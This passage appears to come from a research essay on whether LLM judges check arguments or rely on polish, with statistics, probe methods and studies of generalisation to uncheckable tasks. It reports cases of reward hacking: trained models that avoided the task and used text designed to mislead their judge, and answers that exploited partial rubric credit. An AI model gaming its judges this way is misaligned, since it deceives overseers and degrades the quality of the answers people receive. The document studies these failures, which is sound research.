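| Use questions the backbone can't answer, with all facts stated | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls towards chance |
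| Use solutions by a new writer | Little change | Accuracy falls if the cues change | Little change |
| Compare with a length-and-layout classifier | Beats it, even on a balanced set | Does about as well | Beats it where it knows the answers |
| Compare with a copy trained on shuffled marks | Clear gain | Gain only where the cues are useful | Little or no gain |
| Measure the share of headroom in a domain left out of training | Similar to familiar domains, if it has the facts | Depends on whether the cues are the same | Depends on the backbone's knowledge of the domain |

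Each of the top three rows isolates one explanation. A real judge will probably react in all three, and the size of each reaction shows how much that explanation accounts for its judgments. The results may also differ between domains, since a judge could check arguments in algebra but rely mostly on polish in law.

Researchers should also check the reasons a generative judge writes. A judge that rejects Ben's argument on the ground that land contracts needn't be in writing, for example, hasn't found the fault. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that judges choosing the better of two responses often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique. This happened 26% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

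Passing all these tests would not prove that a judge checks validity, because each test rules out only one shortcut that somebody thought of. Gardner and colleagues describe a similar limit in contrast sets, which can show that a model fails to draw the right distinction but can't confirm that it succeeds, because nobody can test every variation.

### How many questions does it take?

If a judge is right on a proportion p of n independent questions, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 150 questions and an accuracy near 50%, this is √(0.25/150), or about 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends nearly twice that far in each direction, so a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from 42% to 58%.

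Comparing two judges on different questions is less precise still, because both scores are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 4.1, or 5.8 points, so only a gap of at least about 11 points would be statistically significant. If the judges mark the same solutions, researchers can ignore the cases where both are right or both are wrong. Suppose exactly one judge is right in 15 of the 150 cases. The standard error of the difference is then at most (√15)/150, or 2.6 points, so a gap of about 5 points would be significant.

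Repeated sampling also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 questions and an accuracy of 50%. To be told apart, two models must differ by 11 points with unpaired scores, 8 with paired scores, and 2 to 4 with paired scores averaged over many answers per question. A discriminative judge always gives the same solution the same score, so rescoring a solution adds no information, but researchers can sample several sets of solutions for the judge to choose from.

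Researchers can decide how many questions a test needs by choosing the smallest gap they care about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 questions under fairly favourable assumptions. A study with 150 questions per subject can therefore detect a large failure of transfer, but it can't rank subjects whose gains differ by a point or two.

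The crossed design has the same limits. If each of the invented judge's four acceptance rates came from 150 independent solutions, the effects of validity and polish would each have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The effects, 50 points for validity and 25 for polish, would be clearly different from zero and from each other. The 10-point difference between the effect of validity in polished solutions and in unpolished ones would have a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be chance. Even a fall in the effect of validity from 50 points in mathematics to 42 in law would not be statistically significant.

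These calculations assume that solutions are independent, but four versions of one solution are closely related, as are 20 arguments with the same structure. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions were about the same passage. The usual remedies are to use a standard error formula that accounts for the groups, or to resample whole questions or structures instead of single items. If 30 structures each appear in 20 subjects, the effective sample size for claims about new structures may be closer to 30 than to 600.

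Testing many subjects also raises the risk of a false positive. If a judge has no real effect in any of 14 subjects and the tests are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for all the comparisons, including those a researcher might not want to report.

### What can defeat the tests

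The most serious danger is that a rewrite changes more than it should. In an experiment in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), film reviews that began with a vowel were also full of typing errors. When GPT-4o rewrote one to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typing. The reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean typing, so comparing them gives the right answer, that the first letter has no effect.

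Rewriting twice works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature under study. Both conditions may fail when that feature is validity. A language model asked to polish an invalid solution may also fix the error, with no sign that it has done so, while a valid solution has no error to fix. If asked to make a solution plainer, the model may delete a step the argument needs. Someone who knows the subject, or a proof checker where one exists, has to confirm that every valid solution is still valid after rewriting and every invalid one is still invalid.

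RM-Bench shows how large such changes might be. GPT-4o produced its unformatted responses by removing the formatting from detailed ones, supposedly without changing the content. In the safety questions, this cut the average right response from 385 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to 172. Formatting marks probably don't make up more than half the text, so some of the apparent effect of formatting may come from missing content. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) accepts that a rewrite can't change exactly one feature, and treats versions written by language models as approximations.

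A judge may also reject a faulty solution because its backbone memorised the published version in pretraining and the text differs, which would look the same as checking the argument. Testing a harmless edit of the same size, such as renaming a variable throughout, helps to distinguish the two, since a judge that relies on memory may reject that edit too. New problems with invented rules are safer still, because they have no published solution to memorise.

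The labels can also mislead if they come from a model similar to the judge. If a language model mislabels 10% of the test solutions, a judge from the same family that makes exactly the same mistakes will score 100%, while a perfect judge will score 90%. Having a second model confirm the labels doesn't fully solve this. *DeflectBench* (2026) used two models from different laboratories to reduce the bias of a single family, but notes that their agreement shows consistency, not correctness, since both can make the same error. Labels from experts or fixed rules avoid this problem, at least for the part of the test where the validity effect is measured.

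### What a judge's internal activity can add

All these tests examine a judge's verdicts. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* did this with ten open models and 1,280 syllogisms, which paired both valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. When answering without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 100% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 61% of those with unbelievable conclusions.

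The researchers took the model's average activations just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid", which gave them a direction in the space of possible activations. They found a second direction in the same way for statements the model labelled true or false. In the two main models, the similarity between these directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the validity direction and the directions for two unrelated concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13.

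The similarity between the directions could be a coincidence, so the researchers also added or subtracted the truth direction while a model judged validity. This reversed many of its verdicts. How the model represents truth can therefore influence its judgments of validity. The researchers suspect that this link comes from the training data, because valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises.

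For a judge trained on mathematics, the most useful tool may be a probe, a simple classifier that takes the judge's activations as input. Researchers could train one to separate valid from invalid mathematics solutions, then test it on legal arguments. If the probe detects faults that the judge's verdicts miss, the judge has the relevant information but doesn't use it, much as Gick and Holyoak's participants remembered the general's story without applying it. Changing how the judge turns its activations into a score might then help more than further training on law.

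A probe can also rely on shortcuts, so it needs the same precautions: crossed styles, domains left out of its training, and a comparison with a probe of the untrained backbone. If the probe works just as well on the backbone, training on mathematics didn't create the ability.

Probes cannot replace tests of behaviour either. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning first, the average effect of belief on its accuracy fell from 35 points to 10, but across the models the directions for truth and validity stayed about as similar as before. Someone who looked only at the directions would have missed the improvement. An intervention that pushed the model's activations away from judgments of truth reduced the effect of belief to 7 points. This made the model much less biased but hardly improved its logic, as overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

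## Can a judge be trusted on questions whose answers nobody can check?

Researchers need solutions whose quality they already know to test whether a judge checks arguments. They may have none for a business strategy, a philosophical argument, a research plan or a case that an AI system is safe, which are also the subjects where a general judge would be most useful. Any reason to trust a judge on these subjects has to come from how it performs on subjects where researchers can check the answers.

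### When more human marks don't help

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a research task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Fuzziness alone is manageable. Good writing is hard to define, but people recognise it well enough to supply useful marks. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because marks from more people would repeat the same mistake. In the 19th century, for example, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, so a judge trained on their opinions would have marked down a paper that denied it.

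Physics recovered because experiments eventually contradicted the theory. Errors in other subjects are less likely to be corrected. The outcome of a business strategy becomes clear only years later and depends partly on luck, and many philosophical questions have no outcome that could settle them. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with arguments that an advanced AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If such an argument is wrong, people may find out only after the system has done serious harm.

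They see two ways to justify trusting a judge, or any other model, on such tasks. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict it. The other is to assess the hard task itself better, for instance by breaking it into parts that people can check. Neither is reliable yet, so in practice the evidence comes from stand-ins for these tasks.

### The argument from checkable stand-ins

Developers want to train a judge on material they can check and use it on material they can't. They can't measure how well this works, but they can train the judge on one checkable subject, test it on another, and hope that this change resembles the move from checkable to uncheckable material. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) compares this approach to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

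Clymer and colleagues built 69 such changes, or distribution shifts. Most were large changes, such as a different subject, difficulty or language, and the rest tested for particular mistakes. Their main judge, built on Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-30B, chose which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time. After training on Python programming, it was right on 84% of US history questions. That is 87% of the accuracy the same model could achieve if trained on history.

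On the probing shifts, however, judges trained on ordinary instructions often preferred responses that broke a rule when the instruction mentioned a reward for breaking it. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that anyone using them would receive $100. The judges also preferred answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

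To find out why, Clymer and colleagues compared the trained judge with a much simpler rule, which picks the response to which the untrained model assigns the higher probability. The judge was right 66% of the time on average but agreed with this rule 70% of the time, so it was better at predicting which response sounded like ordinary internet text than which one followed the instruction. This helps explain the history result, since correct statements about history are usually also probable text.

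The judge's reliance on probable text was only weakly correlated (0.2) with how often probable responses were the right ones in training, so the judge hadn't simply learned this habit from its training examples. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that models most readily notice features that were common in pretraining, though they have only weak evidence for this.

The benchmark consists of 15 of the 69 shifts, chosen because they were varied and ordinary training generalised badly on them. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to how often judges fail in general, but they do show whether a new training method helps. The best of seven methods was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts. Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

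Suppose a future judge passed all 15 stand-ins. If the task we care about were a random draw from the same population, we could be 95% confident that the judge fails on at most 18% of tasks in that population, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05. With 69 passes, the limit would be about 4%. But the task isn't a random draw, because researchers had to choose stand-ins that somebody could check, and nobody can check the task we care about. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A model can do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, which doesn't help where human judgement is wrong.

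### What later stand-ins showed

Later work has mostly found that generalisation weakens as the test problems become less like the training problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on easy problems helped less as the test problems became harder, and that training on hard problems didn't reliably help with easy ones. This makes it less likely that training on school mathematics would carry over directly to open research questions.

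*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a discriminative model with a generative one that writes out its reasoning first, both trained to predict how well another model's solutions to mathematics problems will turn out. The generative model was only modestly better on familiar problems, but on harder competition problems its squared error was less than half that of the discriminative model. Generative judges may therefore lose less accuracy as problems become unfamiliar, at least while the problems still have definite answers.

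Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most checkable questions used as stand-ins for uncheckable ones lack the complications of real ones. They tested methods that get a model to label statements true or false, using either no labelled examples or labelled examples only from a much easier task, such as comparing two numbers. Adding a remark that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, cut most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. On politicians' statements, nearly all the methods' labels matched political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the model was prompted to judge accuracy.

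Canavan and colleagues also ran a test closer to philosophy and strategy, mixing mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no agreed truth value. A good judge would be confident about the mathematics and noncommittal about the opinions. The methods were about equally confident on both, so nobody could have told from the scores alone which ones were meaningful.

In one test, the stronger model did better. A simple classifier was trained on number comparisons and then used to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a random safe command above a random malicious one 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter version. All these methods used 2024 models without written reasoning, so newer judges may do better.

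### Training that seems to work

A stand-in can also mislead if researchers measure the wrong thing on it. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) studied judges used to train vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The model being trained wrote four answers to each question, and a judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

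This worked on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images. One model's accuracy rose by 9.6 points on the training questions and by 8.0 points on questions held back for testing. Lin then applied the same method, with three models and both judges, to MMMU, which covers 30 college subjects. The last column shows the results of using the correct answers, instead of a judge, to choose the preferred responses.

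| Model being trained | Judge | Change on training questions | Change on held-out questions | Held-out change with correct preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.0 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.7 | −2.3 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.5 | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.3 | +0.5 | +2.3 |
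| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.2 | −4.9 | −2.0 |
| Average | | +3.5 | −1.4 | +0.8 |

Lin calls this silent negative transfer, because the training seems to succeed while the model gets worse at new questions. The average gain of 3.5 points is misleading because it was measured on questions the model had practised on. If a judge picks the right answer to a question more often than the model would, reinforcing the judge's pick raises the model's score on that question, even if the model learns nothing it can use on others.

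However, the average gain also shrank with correct preferences, from 6.7 points on the training questions to 0.8 on the held-out ones, so the training average would have been just as misleading with a perfect judge. The evidence against the judges is that the held-out result was 2.2 points worse with their preferences than with correct ones.

The evidence that the training did harm is also fairly weak, much weaker than the evidence that the gains didn't carry over. There were only 200 held-out questions, so a loss of 1.4 points is about three questions, and all six rows use the same 200. More than half of the total loss comes from the last row, where accuracy on the training questions also fell, so that failure was visible in the training results.

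Lin explains the results by comparing the directions in which different preferences would push the model's parameters. The first angle is between the directions given by the judge's preferences and by correct preferences on the training questions. The second is between the directions given by correct preferences on the training questions and on the held-out ones. If the two angles add up to less than 90°, a small enough training step on the judge's preferences must help at least slightly with the held-out questions. In a MathVista example, the angles were about 41° and 39°, so this guarantee applied. In an MMMU example, they were about 68° and 72°, so it did not, and the judge's preferences pushed the model slightly away from the direction that would help with the held-out questions.

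Lin reduced the damage by keeping only the pairs in which the judge was highly confident of the preferred answer. The average held-out change improved from −1.4 to +1.0, and all six rows improved. Applying this filter doesn't require correct answers, but Lin needed them to discover that it worked and to calculate the angles. With research plans or philosophical arguments, developers would have only the judge's own scores, without held-out accuracy or even the misleading accuracy on training questions.

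### Will training on enough checkable subjects suffice?

Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the view that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will generalise to tasks that cannot be checked. VersaPRM improved when it was trained on more varied subjects, which gives this view some support. Models have also become good at fuzzy tasks such as writing.

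Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is the wrong example, because people can mark it reliably and so models probably learned it from human feedback rather than by generalising from mathematics. They also argue that training against a reviewer changes which errors remain. Suppose a model's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training removes all the obvious errors, reviewers catch only two of the remaining 20. The work is better, since 18 errors slip through instead of 26, but reviewers now catch only 10% of the errors instead of 74%. If training also introduces new subtle errors, the work could become worse while looking better.

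Rewarding correct answers may not even produce reasoning that a judge can follow. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only its answers. They then deleted the answer from the written reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. If the two guesses matched, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. Sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks. On some puzzles the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Rewarding clear reasoning as well as correct answers fixed the problem without reducing accuracy.

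### Rubrics

A rubric divides a vague question about quality into specific ones. For each prompt, someone writes a list of weighted criteria, a judge decides which ones the response meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that those criteria carry. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used language models to extract research goals and rubrics from scientific papers, then trained a model to write research plans and grade them itself. Machine-learning experts found that the plans improved significantly, which is some of the best evidence for judges in a subject with no answer key. Goel and colleagues also report that training in one scientific field improved plans in others, but that result depends on the reliability of the jury of language models they used to assess the plans.

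Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 36% of wrongly awarded credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion. For example, suppose a rubric on a vomiting child gives five points for naming the signs of dehydration and saying when to seek urgent care, three for recommending small sips of water, and two for asking the child's age. An answer that only names the signs and recommends sips should get 3 out of 10, but a judge that overlooks the second half of the first criterion gives it 8.

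Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using rewards from either a weak or a strong judge. Throughout training, they counted the newly credited answers that a panel of three more capable models unanimously rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
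| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

A better judge therefore helped a great deal, but the rubrics had a weakness that no judge could correct. About 90% of their weight was for including something, and only 9% was for checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. After the model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when comparing them without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.1 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

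It is unclear which verdict is right. Recent judges often mark down padded answers, so the panel may have scored the trained model's long answers lower partly because of their length. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the same model improved throughout training, but those rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found that incorrect claims became more common as the answers grew longer, which is a serious problem in medical advice.

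### Several judges

Using several judges should help if their mistakes are independent. For example, if three judges each accept 10% of bad arguments, all three will accept the same bad argument only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from a blind spot they all share, all three will accept a bad argument about 5% of the time. Without knowing the right answers, developers can measure how often the judges disagree, but not how often they agree on a mistake.

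*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that judges from different developers can miss the same flaws. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the true standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its marks, used those judges to train other models on open-ended requests, and had gpt-oss-120b mark those models' responses.

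Models trained with discriminative judges soon got almost the highest possible marks from those judges, while their marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it either, though they brought the judges' marks closer to gpt-oss-120b's. Generative judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning seemed to solve the problem, since both sets of marks rose together.

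The researchers then read 100 outputs of one of the successful models and found that all of them avoided the task and used text designed to mislead the judge. The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1 in a public test of creative writing, where this 8-billion-parameter model beat a much stronger system about 90% of the time. Ordinary tests of the judges had not revealed the problem. A discriminative judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a generative one with 4 billion (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the two had opposite effects in training.

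A person could see through these outputs at a glance, so the remedy for essays and stories is to have people read a sample. That may not be enough for a long safety argument. In their survey of training without human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that models and judges may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make gaming harder by varying the rubric reward during training, so that a model can't rely on a simple template. It also has a stronger judge from another model family mark the same responses, and treats a growing gap between the two judges' scores as a sign of gaming. This check is useful, but the results of Liu and colleagues show that the absence of a gap is little evidence against gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't involve a judge. They measure how closely a model's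 ordinary answers resemble those it gives when shown the rubric. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's marks, and it levelled off or reversed when training with a weak judge stopped helping. However, they could validate it only against the panel, so it may miss whatever the panel misses.

### Better stand-ins

One way to make stand-ins resemble the real problem more closely is to plant a fault in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a judge known biases and tracks how a model learns to exploit them. Researchers can then determine whether the model exploited a planted bias, even though the quality of its open-ended answers remains debatable.

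Bowkis and colleagues suggest two others. The first uses tasks that experts can assess but non-experts can't. Non-experts work on them with the judge's help, and experts then mark the results to see whether the judge improves on the non-experts' own judgement. This can't reveal mistakes that the experts share with the judge.

The second is to use research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ends. A judge could read the proposals that competed before the solution and pick the most promising, and researchers could compare its choice with what happened. In 1880, for example, such a judge would have assessed the case for the ether before the experiments, and its marks could have been corrected later. Only recent results qualify, because a newer model may simply remember how an older dispute ended. The collection would also leave out all questions that are still unsettled,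 and these may be unsettled because they are harder to judge.
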